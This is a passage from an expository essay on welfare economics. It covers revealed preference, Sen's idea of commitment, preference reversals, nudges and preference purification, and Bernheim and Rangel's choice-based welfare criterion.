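As with Jack's circular preferences, economists need some limit on how they describe options. If an observer may include the menu in the description of every option, the guest's first menu contains "nothing, when one apple is left" and "apple A, when one apple is left". Her second contains "nothing, when two apples are left" and so on. If the same menu comes up twice, the observer can add the date, so no option ever appears on more than one menu. But a person breaks the weak axiom only by reversing a choice between two options that appear together on two menus. With these descriptions, no record of choices, however erratic, could break the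 axiom, so passing it would be meaningless.

Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, try to save the theory without changing the options. They add a list of what a norm forbids, in which each entry pairs a menu with an option that the person may not choose from it. The dinner guest's list has one entry, which forbids apple A when the menu is apple A or nothing. A choice now reveals a preference only over the other permitted options. Taking nothing from the first menu reveals no preference, because it was the only permitted option. It therefore does not conflict with taking apple A from the second menu, which reveals that she prefers apple A to nothing.

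Bossert and Suzumura's method has the advantage of recording that the guest likes apples, which is what an observer would want to know. But they place almost no restrictions on what the list may contain. An observer could write a list that forbids everything on each menu except what the person chose, and any choices would then fit. The method is therefore informative only if the observer knows the norm from some other source. They accept Sen's point that nobody can judge whether choices are rational from their internal structure alone.

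Redescribing the options also relies on a judgment from outside the record of choices. Under Broome's rule, taking the last apple is a different option from taking one of two, because it is reasonable to want to avoid greed, but an apple on Tuesday is probably not a different option from an otherwise identical apple on Wednesday. Dowding (2002), in *Revealed Preference and External Reference*, defends the standard theory but grants that an observer has to look beyond choices to motives to find out whether someone is inconsistent.

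Economists can reply that further choices can help to test a redescription. If politeness explains why the guest left the apple, she should take the last one when she is eating alone, and accept it if the host hands it to her. If she still refuses, the explanation is probably wrong. Further choices therefore limit how the observer can explain her behaviour, but he needs an idea of her motive before he knows which choices to look for.

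A host who wants his guest to have a pleasant evening needs to know whether she would enjoy the last apple if he gave it to her. The redescribed ranking shows only that she would rather have nothing than take it herself.

### Whether commitment falls outside preference

Sen described commitment as involving choice against one's preferences, and *Amartya Sen's commitments* similarly describes it as bringing about an outcome that "we don't subjectively prefer". The philosopher Daniel Hausman objected to this description in *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference* (2005). Like Sen, he rejects revealed preference theory, but he thinks economists should keep a single concept of preference that covers everything that matters to a person, including her commitments. On this view, the woman who gives up a good dinner to oppose torture prefers to give, and economists should study the different reasons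 for that preference.

Hausman's proposal makes choices easier to explain. If preference excludes commitment, an economist who knows that the donor prefers the dinner still can't say what she will do until he knows how she weighs that preference against her principles. Hausman's definition of preference already includes that weighing, so the economist can predict her choice from her preference alone. The "rational fool" of Sen's title has one ranking that is supposed to represent his interests, his welfare, his idea of what ought to be done and his actual choices, which Sen thought was too much for a single ranking. Hausman can avoid this problem because he doesn't use the ranking to represent welfare.

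Philip Pettit raised a different objection in *Construing Sen on Commitment* (2005). It concerns a distinction that Sen had drawn in the 1980s between three assumptions within the idea of self-interest. Cudd sets them out roughly as follows:

| Assumption | What it means | Someone who violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-centred welfare | A person's welfare depends only on her own consumption | The donor who loses sleep over torture |
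| Self-welfare goal | Her only goal is her own welfare | The donor who sleeps soundly but thinks torture is wrong |
| Self-goal choice | She always chooses what best serves her own goals | Someone who acts on another person's goals without adopting them |

Economists can easily give up the first assumption, and if they give up the second, they can still describe a person as pursuing goals. Pettit calls commitment that violates the second assumption goal-modifying, because it changes what the person is trying to achieve. He doubts that goal-displacing commitment, which violates the third, makes sense. Someone who acts intentionally must, it seems, be pursuing some goal of her own, even if that goal is to help someone else with his.

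Sen later gave an example in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). A passenger in a window seat is enjoying the sun when her neighbour asks her to lower the blind so that he can play a computer game. She thinks the game is silly and that he would do better to read the news, but she lowers the blind. Sen holds that she lets him pursue his goal without making it hers. Pettit could reply that she has a goal of being considerate, and that lowering the blind serves it.

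Cudd presents the problem as a dilemma. If the passenger's reason for acting comes from outside her, it is hard to see how the act is hers. If it comes from her own goals, her commitment has not displaced them. Cudd answers that some commitments are tacit, meaning that they govern what a person does without her ever consciously adopting them. A passenger might lower the blind out of habitual courtesy, without thinking of any goal. This fits much everyday behaviour, but Pettit's account seems better for deliberate sacrifices, where people can usually say what they are trying to achieve.

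Even if Hausman's and Pettit's conclusions are both correct, they do not justify inferring welfare from choice. If commitment is part of preference, Sen was wrong to say that the donor chose against her preferences, and standard theory can represent her choice with a utility function. But she still gave up a dinner that would have been better for her.

How much this matters depends on the choice. Sen thought that commitment had little influence on most everyday shopping, apart from occasional acts such as refusing to buy South African avocados during apartheid. He thought it much more important in voting, in people's work, and in decisions about public goods, which benefit people whether or not they paid. Economists who use coffee purchases to estimate what a lower price is worth to buyers can therefore have some confidence that the buyers were acting for their own benefit. They have less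 reason for confidence when they ask households what they would pay to protect a wilderness they never expect to visit.

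## Inconsistent choices and the attempt to correct for mistakes, from the 1970s

A person who chooses only for her own benefit can still misjudge her options, or choose differently when someone presents the same options in another way. From the 1970s, psychologists and later economists collected evidence that people do both, with real money at stake and in decisions as large as those about pensions. Economists who wanted to keep inferring welfare from choice then had to decide which choices to rely on.

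### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, paired bets that were worth almost the same on average but differed in how they paid out. One of their pairs was:

| | Prize | Possible loss | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of winning $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
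| Long shot | 33% chance of winning $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

In their first experiment, 173 male students said which bet in each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price they would accept for it. If both answers came from a single ranking, a student would ask more for the bet he had chosen. But 127 of the 173 asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

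The students chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot in 42.5% of cases, and did the opposite in only 3.1%, a difference far too large to come from random slips. They weren't indifferent between the bets either, since they reported equally strong preferences whether or not they went on to reverse them. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that someone naming a price starts from the prize and doesn't adjust far enough for the odds. On average, the students priced the long shots $3.56 above what they were worth, and the safe bets 7 cents below.

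The reversals became less common when people stated what they would pay for a bet instead of what they would accept to sell it. They persisted when 14 students played the bets for real money on a roulette wheel, after making each choice and naming each price three times. Six students reversed at every opportunity, and five others did so sometimes. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among casino patrons in Las Vegas (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*).

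Lichtenstein and Slovic recorded the answers of one student whose choices contradicted his prices. Three times he chose a bet that would almost certainly win him 400 points over a long shot at 1,600, but his final prices were 400 points for the safe bet and 550 for the long shot. A trader could therefore sell him the long shot for 550 points, let him swap it for the safe bet, and buy that back for 400. The student would be 150 points poorer and own neither bet, and the trader could repeat the same trades.

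The experimenters interviewed 11 of the 14 students and urged them to remove their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three only after hearing how a trader could exploit them. The other two insisted that their answers reflected how they really felt. The reversals undermine the inference from choice to preference, because a student seems to prefer one bet when choosing between the two and the other when pricing them.

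### Pension plans that people joined by doing nothing

A frame is a feature of the situation that can change a choice without changing the options. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) studied one such frame, the default in a 401(k), an American workplace pension plan. They compared employees hired before and after automatic enrolment, under which new employees join the plan unless they opt out.

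Participation was significantly higher under automatic enrolment. A substantial fraction of the employees who joined this way kept both the default contribution rate and the default investment fund, a combination that hardly any of those hired earlier had chosen. An observer would conclude that few people or many people want this combination, depending on which group they looked at.

Madrian and Shea attribute the pattern partly to inertia and partly to employees' taking the default as investment advice. An employee who never got round to the paperwork has barely made a choice, so her contribution rate is weak evidence of what she prefers. One who took the default as advice did choose, but she relied on a belief about what her employer recommended, and that belief could be wrong. Either way, it is hard to see why the best contribution rate for someone's retirement should depend on the default.

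### Paying more for a worse health plan

Some choices are mistakes by almost any standard. American health plans usually have a deductible, an amount that the patient must pay each year before the insurer starts to pay. Suppose two plans are identical except that one has a $1,000 deductible and costs $1,000 a year, while the other has a $500 deductible and costs $1,600. If each insurer pays everything above the deductible, the totals are:

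| Medical bills in the year | Total cost with $1,000 deductible | Total cost with $500 deductible |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 | $1,600 |
| $500 | $1,500 | $2,100 |
| $5,000 | $2,000 | $2,100 |

Economists call a health plan with a low deductible dominated if an otherwise identical plan with a higher deductible costs the employee less, whether the employee stays healthy or falls seriously ill. In *Choose to Lose*, Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor (2017) found that nearly all the plans with lower deductibles at a large American firm were dominated in this way. Most of the 23,894 employees whose choices they examined chose dominated plans. *Links Between Puzzles in Household Finance* (2024) cites several other studies with similar findings, and evidence that many workers forgo money their employers would add to their pensions.

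The size of the menu was only a small part of the problem. In follow-up experiments that Bhargava (2015) presented, most people still chose dominated plans from a menu of four that differed only in deductible and price. Most could not work out basic differences in the plans' value. They seemed to choose according to how healthy they thought they were and how much risk they could tolerate, without comparing total costs.

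An employee who expects to be ill and takes the low deductible for safety has a sensible aim, but she has misunderstood which plan achieves it. Her choice therefore doesn't reveal what she thought she was choosing. In Bernheim's terms, her direct judgment is sound and her indirect judgment is wrong. She might also make the same mistake every year, and then no consistency test would detect it. A few employees may have knowingly paid extra to avoid a large bill arriving all at once, but that would not explain why so many people in the experiments could not compare the plans.

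### Decision utility and experienced utility

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman proposed separating two meanings of utility that economists had treated as one. Decision utility is the number that fits a person's choices, as in the utility functions of modern economics. Experienced utility is how good or bad an outcome feels as she lives through it, which is close to what Bentham meant by utility. An outcome can have high decision utility but low experienced utility if people keep choosing it without enjoying it.

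A gap between what people choose and what they would enjoy most need not be a mistake. Norma knew that she would have enjoyed the wine more, but she drank soda because she had to drive home. Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, discuss people who move to a richer neighbourhood and become less happy because their neighbours are better off than they are. Some may have expected this and moved anyway, because they would have disliked themselves for letting envy decide where they lived. Others may have made the same move by mistake, because they wrongly expected to keep comparing themselves with their old neighbours.

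Measures of happiness can reveal a gap to explain, but people's reports of life satisfaction may be as sensitive to framing as their choices, because the weight they give to each part of life depends on what they happen to be thinking about. Treating experienced utility as the whole of welfare also presupposes a mental state theory, which many philosophers reject.

Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) argue in *Choices, situations, and happiness* that economists nevertheless need either such measures or additional assumptions, because choices alone can never establish what makes someone better off. As with Bernheim's guilty partner, a person may value an outcome more when someone else imposes it. Even a woman who always picks cake over a painful death might, as far as her choices show, be happiest if someone forced the death on her. Nobody believes this, but we rule it out by common sense rather than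 from anything she chose.

Kőszegi and Rabin think that inferring welfare from choice, with sensible assumptions, is the best method anyone has devised, but they argue that every version of it relies on assumptions that choices can't confirm. If so, economists have no special reason to insist on assuming perfect rationality.

### Inferring a false belief and a true preference together

In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), Kőszegi and Rabin set out a method that doesn't need that assumption. The economist begins with a situation where what a person wants is obvious, so that her bets reveal what she believes. He then compares her beliefs with the actual odds. If they differ, he looks for a theory of her mistake that also explains her behaviour elsewhere, and uses that theory to work out what she wants in situations where her preferences are less obvious.

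Their shorter paper contains a good example. A woman watches a fair coin land heads three times and then chooses between two bets on the next flip:

| | If heads | If tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | $120 | $90 |
| Bet B | $85 | $120 |

She takes bet B. With a fair coin, each bet gives her an even chance of $120, but otherwise bet A pays $90 and bet B pays $85. Bet B is therefore worse for anyone who simply wants money, whatever her attitude to risk. Before she had seen any flips, she chose bet A. After three tails, she makes the opposite mistake and accepts a worse bet that pays more on heads.

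No sensible aim fits this pattern, but a false belief does. She seems to think that after a run of heads, tails is "due", an error known as the gambler's fallacy. If she cares only about her average winnings and thinks the chance of tails is t, she will choose bet B when

85(1 − t) + 120t > 120(1 − t) + 90t,

which simplifies to t > 7/13. Her choice therefore implies that she puts the chance of tails above about 54%.

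Now suppose the prizes are fruit. After three heads, she would rather have four apples if the coin lands heads and four oranges if it lands tails than five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. An economist who assumed that she knew the true odds could not explain this choice, because she is turning down an even chance of five of either fruit for an even chance of four. Once he knows about her fallacy, he can see that she gave up some fruit to get the oranges on tails, which she thinks is more likely, so she must like oranges more than apples. If she thinks tails has a 60% chance, and each extra piece of fruit is worth as much to her as the last, an orange must be worth more to her than three and a half apples. A friend who wants to give her what she prefers should therefore give her oranges directly, without a bet on the coin.

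The inference depends on assuming that a dollar is worth the same to her however the coin lands. Her bets can't confirm this, because a woman who knew the odds but enjoyed betting on tails after a run of heads would make the same choices, and her choice of fruit would reveal nothing about oranges. Researchers in machine learning later proved a matching theorem about reward functions. Kőszegi and Rabin call their assumption "painfully reasonable", and for coin flips it surely is. It is less reasonable for an investor who bets that the stock market will fall. If he owns shares, he may bet this way without expecting a fall, because he would need the money more if one happened.

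Kőszegi and Rabin apply a similar method to beliefs about one's own future behaviour. A person predicts what she will choose and receives a small sum if she is right. Suppose that when she is hungry she bets on ordering a full meal next week, and when she has just eaten she bets on a starter, but what she orders depends only on how hungry she is at the time. She is losing money because she expects her future tastes to resemble her present ones, an error called projection bias. They also cite an experiment in which long-term heroin addicts valued a future dose of a heroin substitute. Addicts who had recently had a dose valued it significantly less than those who were going without, although both groups were valuing the same dose at the same future time.

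An economist who identifies a mistake does not always know what to do about it. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who wants and expects to give birth without anaesthetic but asks for it during labour. Her later choice is the better guide to her welfare if she had failed to imagine the pain, but her earlier choice is the better guide if the pain made her lose her self-control. Both explanations fit what she did, so Kőszegi and Rabin suggest looking for other behaviour that the two explanations predict differently. This may show which process was at work, but calling the process a loss of self-control already treats her earlier plan as the better guide to her welfare.

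### Latent preferences and a circular definition

Kőszegi and Rabin's method is part of behavioural welfare economics, a programme that tries to recover people's latent preferences, the consistent preferences they are supposed to have beneath their mistaken or inconsistent choices. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler made the idea famous with their proposals for "nudges", changes of frame that steer people towards better choices without removing any options. They say that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves", by which they mean judged by the choices people would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

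Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker proposed a way to correct for mistakes in people's choices. In their example, a doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once gave inconsistent answers to a survey about medical risks. The doctor fits a psychological model to the answers, in which the patient misjudges probabilities and gives losses more weight than equal gains. He then removes both distortions and chooses according to the preferences that remain.

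It is hard to say what counts as a distortion. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss an experiment with coffee mugs. Some students chose between a mug and various sums of money. Others received a mug and said whether they would sell it for each of those sums. Everyone could go home with either a mug or money, but the median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. The usual explanation is that giving up a mug feels like a loss.

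If the doctor's method treated that feeling as a distortion, it would count $3.12 as roughly the mug's true value and the rest of the sellers' price as error. The students' answers don't require this interpretation. Someone who thinks that losing a possession really is worse than never having had it could equally say that the choosers undervalued the mug.

The definitions of mistake and latent preference therefore risk being circular. A mistake is a choice that departs from a person's latent preferences, and an economist infers those preferences from her choices that are not mistakes. To use either definition, he must already have applied the other. He could avoid the problem by relying only on choices that never conflict, as Bernheim and Antonio Rangel propose, but then he could not say how much the mug is worth.

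An independent standard of error avoids this circularity. The gambler is wrong because each coin toss is independent of the last, and the employee is wrong because one plan costs more however ill she is. Infante and colleagues accept corrections of this kind, for example when households pay more than they need to for identical electricity. But many of the findings that made behavioural economics famous provide no such standard. In another experiment they discuss, workers picked a snack for delivery a week later and were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier. A dietician might say that hunger led these workers to choose badly, but a worker could reply that people who have just had lunch forget how good chocolate is.

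### The rational agent inside the person

Infante and colleagues argue that the search for latent preferences treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The inner agent always knows what it prefers, but inattention, temptation and faulty arithmetic in the shell keep it from acting on those preferences. The critics mean this as a metaphor, and their objection is that economists assume, without evidence, that everyone can form consistent preferences that don't depend on how the options are framed.

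To test this assumption, they imagine an ordinary man called Joe in a cafeteria that sells cake and fruit. Joe tends to take whichever is at the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but also has perfect information, intelligence, memory and self-control. On Sunstein and Thaler's view, SuperReasoner's choices reveal Joe's latent preferences and so should not depend on where the cake is.

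Infante and colleagues see no reason to expect this. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and what it would do to his health, but these facts may not settle which snack is better overall. If they don't, he still feels Joe's inclination to take whatever is in front, and he can act on it without violating any principle of good reasoning. If an economist insisted that a truly rational person must have a ranking, SuperReasoner would have to invent one, perhaps arbitrarily, and it would be odd to say that this invented ranking had been latent in Joe.

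Their other argument is psychological. Moving the cake to the front makes Joe pay more attention to its taste, and this is enough to explain why he takes it. Calling some other distribution of attention correct adds nothing to the explanation. Defenders of the inner agent might identify it with the slow, reflective thinking that Kahneman called System 2, rather than the fast, automatic System 1. But slow thinking may have evolved mainly to deal with problems that fast thinking can't handle, and nobody has shown that it can produce a complete and consistent ranking by itself.

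### Replies from Hausman and Beck

Daniel Hausman's book had supplied the name "preference purification" for the search for latent preferences. In 2016 he agreed that there are no inner rational agents but denied that he needed to assume one. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. According to Hausman, these facts about the actual Joe are enough to conclude that he would prefer fruit if he were not making a mistake. Hausman treats such a preference only as evidence of what is good for Joe, because he rejects the view that welfare consists in satisfying preferences.

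Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answered by adding detail to the story. When Joe sees his waistline in a mirror, he regrets the cake. But if he had arrived at the cafeteria with too little money for cake, he might have regretted having to eat fruit. He cares about small pleasures and spontaneity as well as health, and he weighs them differently in different places. Asking him which setting brings out his true self would not help, because his answer might also depend on where he was asked. They add that even a carefully neutral experiment would not always settle what someone prefers. Asking people to choose between two bets and asking them to price each one both look like fair methods, yet they lead to opposite conclusions about which bet people prefer.

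This reply is convincing about their Joe but less so about Hausman's. If Hausman's Joe regrets the cake nearly everywhere except at the counter, that is some evidence, though not proof, of what he cares about most. The method works best when a person's judgments mostly agree, so it is less useful to economists who wanted it for cases where those judgments conflict.

Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, presents the underlying problem as a dilemma. If latent preferences are actual states of mind, then everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against her own better judgment, which is hard to believe of the students with their bets. If they are only the preferences she would have under ideal conditions, they may have little to do with what she wants now. Someone who already knew everything might not want to read, but that doesn't mean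 reading is of no interest to her as she is.

Beck (2022), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, accepts that purified preferences are hypothetical. "Econ" is Sunstein and Thaler's word for the perfectly rational human of economics textbooks. Beck's account relies on structural rationality, which requires a person's beliefs, intentions and preferences to fit together, regardless of the reasoning that produced them. A person's purified preferences are those they would have if their attitudes were coherent but otherwise as close as possible to their actual ones. Economists can then describe these preferences without assuming that an inner reasoner has already worked them out.

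In Hausman's example, Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit over cake, and knows that the choice is up to him, but he intends to take the cake. Replacing that one intention makes his attitudes coherent, so his purified preference is for fruit.

Dropping the intention to stay healthy would also make Joe coherent, and it too is only one change. Beck acknowledges this problem and proposes to break such ties with outside evidence, such as the widely accepted belief that good health is usually good for people. This is legitimate only if preferences are evidence of welfare, as Hausman holds, and welfare does not simply consist in satisfying them. Beck gives the general belief about health little weight on its own, and would let a coherent preference for cake override it.

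Beck's account answers the objection about an inner agent but leaves much undecided. When the tie-breaker is used, the choice between two possible Joes depends on a view about health rather than on Joe's own attitudes. A student who chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot could become coherent by changing either answer, and no common belief about welfare settles which one to change. In the example of the mirror and the counter, Joe may not be incoherent at all if he has never formed a firm intention about cake.

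### Valuing opportunity instead of satisfied preference

Robert Sugden, one of the three critics, concludes that economists should stop trying to find out which outcomes people really prefer. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he proposes an opportunity criterion. As Thoma sets it out, a person's position improves whenever she keeps all her existing options and gains at least one more. Sugden addresses the criterion to citizens, not to a planner who manages their welfare. Each citizen can see that it is in her interest to be able to get whatever she turns out to want, even if she can't predict what that will be.

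The criterion works fairly well for the price cut on coffee. The shopper can still buy everything she could before, and more, so her opportunities have grown whether or not her choices are consistent with any ranking. An economist who uses the criterion doesn't need to decide whether Joe's true self is the one at the counter or the one in front of the mirror.

However, the criterion can't rank most changes, because they take away some options and add others. The bread and milk shopper could have bought 30 pints of milk in the first year and only 26 in the later one, but her maximum number of whole loaves rose from 15 to 17. Neither year's opportunities include all of the other's, so the criterion can't rank the two years, although her purchases were enough to show, by the standards of traditional welfare economics, that her real income had risen. Thoma notes that Sugden offers no other method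 for ranking such cases. She also argues that the failure of latent preferences doesn't force economists to accept such an incomplete ranking.

An extra option can also make a person worse off. Kőszegi and Rabin describe someone who would be happier with only an apple available than with an apple and some candy, because the candy tempts her. She might never remove the candy herself, since doing so would make her feel weak. Under the criterion, adding the candy would count as an improvement.

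The opportunity criterion gives no reason to prefer one pension default to another, because employees can choose the same contribution rates and funds under both. If an employer withdrew the dominated health plans, employees who would have chosen them would save money every year, sick or well, but by this criterion the change would be purely a loss to them.

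## Welfare defined by choice alone, from 2005

The argument over Joe and his cake was based on the idea that his choices are evidence of something else, such as a latent preference. Other economists responded to the behavioural findings by dropping that idea while keeping choice as the standard of welfare.

### Economics without the mind

The Princeton theorists Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) made the most uncompromising case for defining welfare by choice alone in *The Case for Mindless Economics*. They were replying to behavioural economists and to neuroeconomists, who study economic decisions with brain scans and similar evidence. They argued that economics is a theory of choices and makes no claims about the brain, so facts about the brain can't contradict it. Bryan Caplan criticises the essay in *A Verdict on Mindless Economics*, on the blog Bet On It, but he accepts this point, saying that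 nobody would let a study of cats count against a theorem about prime numbers.

Gul and Pesendorfer hold that x is better for a person than y if and only if she would choose x over y, given the opportunity. They write that welfare is "defined to be synonymous with choice behavior" (quoted in Schipper 2009, *How Mindless is Standard Economics Really?*). By this definition, the coffee shopper gains from a price cut if she would choose the lower price, and an economist need not ask whether it makes her happier.

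Gul and Pesendorfer allow psychology to suggest new theories. In an earlier paper on temptation, they described someone who wants a vegetarian lunch but expects to crave a hamburger by midday. She may pick a vegetarian restaurant even if she would resist the hamburger and order the same vegetarian dish at a restaurant that served both. In standard theory an extra option never makes a menu worse, so her choice of restaurant supports a different theory. Once economists have a theory that predicts such choices, Gul and Pesendorfer consider the craving that inspired it irrelevant. If adding cravings to a theory leads to no new predictions about choices, they call the change "vacuous".

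### A definition or a reason

If equating welfare with choice is only a definition, a minister who hears that a new tax would make a woman better off learns only that she would choose it. He can still ask why he should introduce it. A shop that defined "healthy food" as whatever sold best would give its customers no new reason to eat crisps, and the economists' definition likewise gives the minister no new reason to promote welfare.

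The definition can give him a reason only if it includes the moral claim that governments should give people what they would choose. He may have good reasons to accept this claim, but they are not part of the definition. Ian Little had been more open about this when he based welfare economics on an explicit value judgment.

A defender could reply that economists can use the definition without recommending anything. For example, an economist can accurately report that a trading rule leaves two people with goods they would both choose to swap, whether or not swapping would be good. This use is legitimate, and much academic work needs no more. But an economist who tells a government to cut a tax because people would be better off is making a recommendation, which the definition can't justify.

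### The machine in the black box

Schipper objects that standard economics already relies on evidence other than choice. Suppose a black box selects x when it could have had y. Under Gul and Pesendorfer's definition, x is better for whatever is inside. If the box turned out to contain a machine, most economists would withdraw that claim about welfare, even though the choices had not changed. They had evidently assumed that the chooser was human.

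Further choices can't confirm that assumption. Schipper imagines Bob, who wants to be sure Ann is human before he proposes. He offers her a bet that pays $100 if no odd number is the sum of two even numbers, but she gets nothing unless she explicitly accepts it. Any educated person can see that she should accept. A machine that checks the odd numbers one by one for a counterexample will search for ever and never collect. But a machine that always says yes would pass this test, and if Bob reverses the bet to catch it, some other machine would pass both versions. For any finite set of menus, an engineer could build a machine that copies a person's choices from a stored table.

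Schipper argues that anyone who says machines have welfare too would have to say which machines, and he proves that no general procedure can decide, for every machine, whether its choices satisfy a given set of axioms. He takes any computer program and builds a machine that runs the program first, then makes orderly choices if the program finishes. To find out whether this machine satisfies the axioms, we would have to know whether the program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can determine this for every program. This objection is limited, because the difficulty comes from machines that may never answer. If a machine answers every menu in a finite set, an economist can check its answers against the axioms.

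The black box example is harder to dismiss. Gul and Pesendorfer could stipulate that economics is about people, but they would still need to explain why a person's choices matter for welfare when a machine's identical choices do not, and any explanation would have to include something besides the choices.

Economists also need other evidence because people often never face the relevant choice. Bernheim points out that a typical person makes no choice that measurably affects the risk of an oil spill. He suggests using people's reports of their well-being, among other evidence, to predict what they would choose if they could.

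### Choices that never conflict

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008, published in a journal in 2009), Bernheim and Rangel also defined welfare by choice, but they wanted a definition that would work when choices conflict. They argued that choices can guide policy "because they are choices, not because they reflect something else".

They describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d). X is the menu and d is the frame, which can include the time at which the person decides. C(X, d) is the set of options she is willing to choose in that situation. The economist decides which situations to learn from, and these form the welfare-relevant domain. Within that domain, x is unambiguously chosen over y, written x P* y, if:

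for every (X, d) where X contains both x and y, C(X, d) does not contain y.

In words, she never chooses y when x is available.

An economist could remove every conflict by writing the frame into the options, as with the dinner guest's last apple. To prevent this, Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature stays the same when someone else makes the decision. A red car is still red if an official picks it for a buyer, so its colour belongs to the option. The time of the buyer's choice belongs to the frame, because nothing the official picks can be "chosen by the buyer at four o'clock". If economists included that time in the option, the official would be choosing among things the buyer had never faced, and her choices could not guide him. Bernheim and Rangel recognise that other economists may draw the line differently.

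Bernheim gives the example of Norman, who orders lunch for a meeting a week away. Norman may order differently at 1 pm, when he has just eaten, and at 4 pm, when he is hungry. Suppose he would choose as follows:

| Menu | Ordering at 1 pm | Ordering at 4 pm |
|---|---|---|
| Salad or sandwich | Salad | Sandwich |
| Salad or soup | Salad | Salad |
| Sandwich or soup | Sandwich | Sandwich |
| Salad, sandwich or soup | Salad | Sandwich |

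Norman never orders soup when he could have a salad or a sandwich, so he unambiguously chooses each of them over soup. He chooses the salad over the sandwich at one of the two times and the sandwich over the salad at the other, so he does not unambiguously choose either over the other. By this standard, a colleague who replaces his soup with a salad makes him better off, but if she replaces his salad with a sandwich, the standard does not determine whether he is better or worse off.

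P* never produces a cycle. Suppose a shopper unambiguously chose apples over pears, pears over plums and plums over apples. If she were offered all three, she could not take pears, because apples are available, or plums, because pears are available, or apples, because plums are available. But she has to take something, so the three rankings cannot all hold. The same argument works for cycles of any length.

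This proof requires the domain to include every finite menu in at least one frame. The fruit shopper whose purchases formed a cycle could never afford all three fruits on the same day. If she now faces all three and takes apples, the comparison between apples and plums becomes undecided, because on Wednesday she took plums when she could have had apples. She still unambiguously chooses apples over pears and pears over plums, but not apples over plums, so P* is not always transitive. But P* has no cycles, so every finite menu contains at least one option that no other option on the menu beats.

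Bernheim later proved that P* is the only relation without cycles that meets two other requirements:

- If she never chooses y when x is available, then x is better than y.
- If she chooses y from a menu in the domain, then nothing else on that menu is better than y.

This is because every pair of options falls under one of these rules. Either she never chooses y when x is available, so x must be better, or she sometimes does, so x can't be better. The second rule is reasonable only if the economist has already removed mistaken choices from the domain.

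### An object worth between $3 and $5

When a person's valuation changes with the frame, P* gives a range of values. In Bernheim's example, the lowest price someone would accept for an object varies between $3 and $5, depending on the frame. An economist can conclude that owning the object is worth between $3 and $5 to her without deciding which amount is correct. If v(d) is the lowest price she would accept in frame d, the range runs from the smallest to the largest v(d) across the domain.

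By this standard, a programme that provides the object is worth its cost at $2 but not at $6, and at $4 the answer is undecided. The range may narrow if the economist finds good reason to exclude some frames.

Bernheim and Rangel also prove that as a person's choices get closer to maximising a single utility function, the range shrinks towards the figure that standard theory gives. Economists who estimate the value of a price cut from slightly inconsistent purchases therefore make only small errors by the standard of P*.

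### Mistakes as misunderstandings

By 2016 Bernheim had changed his account of why choices matter, though he kept P*. He now held that choices matter because they express people's judgments about their own well-being, and he replaced the three premises of standard welfare economics with two. The first is that each person is the best judge of her own well-being when her judgment is direct, or indirect but correctly informed. The second is that when people choose, they try to take what they judge best for their own well-being. These premises would give the minister a reason to respect people's choices, and anyone who doubts them can argue against them.

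Neither premise requires stable preferences. Bernheim thinks "true preferences" are a fiction. A person may be worried about money, enjoying a glass of wine and irritated by a mosquito bite, without any overall sensation of how well she is doing. She weighs these things against each other only when she has to choose or answer a question, and she may weigh them differently each time. Like Infante and colleagues, Bernheim therefore sees no need to assume that Norman's lunch orders reflect a consistent ranking. Norman's choices of the salad and the sandwich may both reflect sound judgments.

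Bernheim argues that economists should trust choices more than survey answers, even if people construct both in much the same way. His reason is that a person deciding for herself is trying to select what will be best for her, and an official deciding for her has the same purpose. When she answers a survey about happiness, she is looking for words that fit, and her answer depends on what she takes "happy" to mean.

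Bernheim counts a choice as a mistake if the chooser misunderstood her options or their consequences, despite having the information she needed, and would have chosen something else from the same menu if she had understood. Norma took the yellow box because she wrongly thought it held bananas, but her choice counts as a mistake only because she likes apples more than the pears it actually held. This definition doesn't refer to true preferences, so it avoids the circularity of earlier definitions.

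Bernheim and Rangel had already given a similar definition in their paper, with the example of an American visitor to London who looks left and steps in front of traffic coming from the right. Taken literally, Gul and Pesendorfer's definition implies that he is better off stepping out, because that is what he chose. They could reply that he would not choose to be hit by a bus, but an economist has to consider what he believed to say that he didn't choose it. Bernheim would pull him back and expect him to be grateful. Regret alone would not prove that the visitor made a mistake, since people can see things differently afterwards, but if he says "I thought it was safe to cross", he is reporting a false belief.

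Bernheim, Sandro Ambuehl and Annamaria Lusardi used this approach to evaluate lessons in personal finance. They compared what people would pay for the same investment described in two ways. For example, one asset is $10 earning 6% a day, compounded for 15 days, and another pays $24 after 15 days. The two are practically identical, because 10 × 1.06¹⁵ is about 24. Suppose Norman would pay up to $12 for the first and $18 for the second. The difference alone does not show which price is mistaken, but if he also fails a test on compound interest, the economist has a reason to exclude the $12 and rely on the $18. By that measure, Norman could lose up to $6 by refusing to buy the first asset at a price between $12 and $18.

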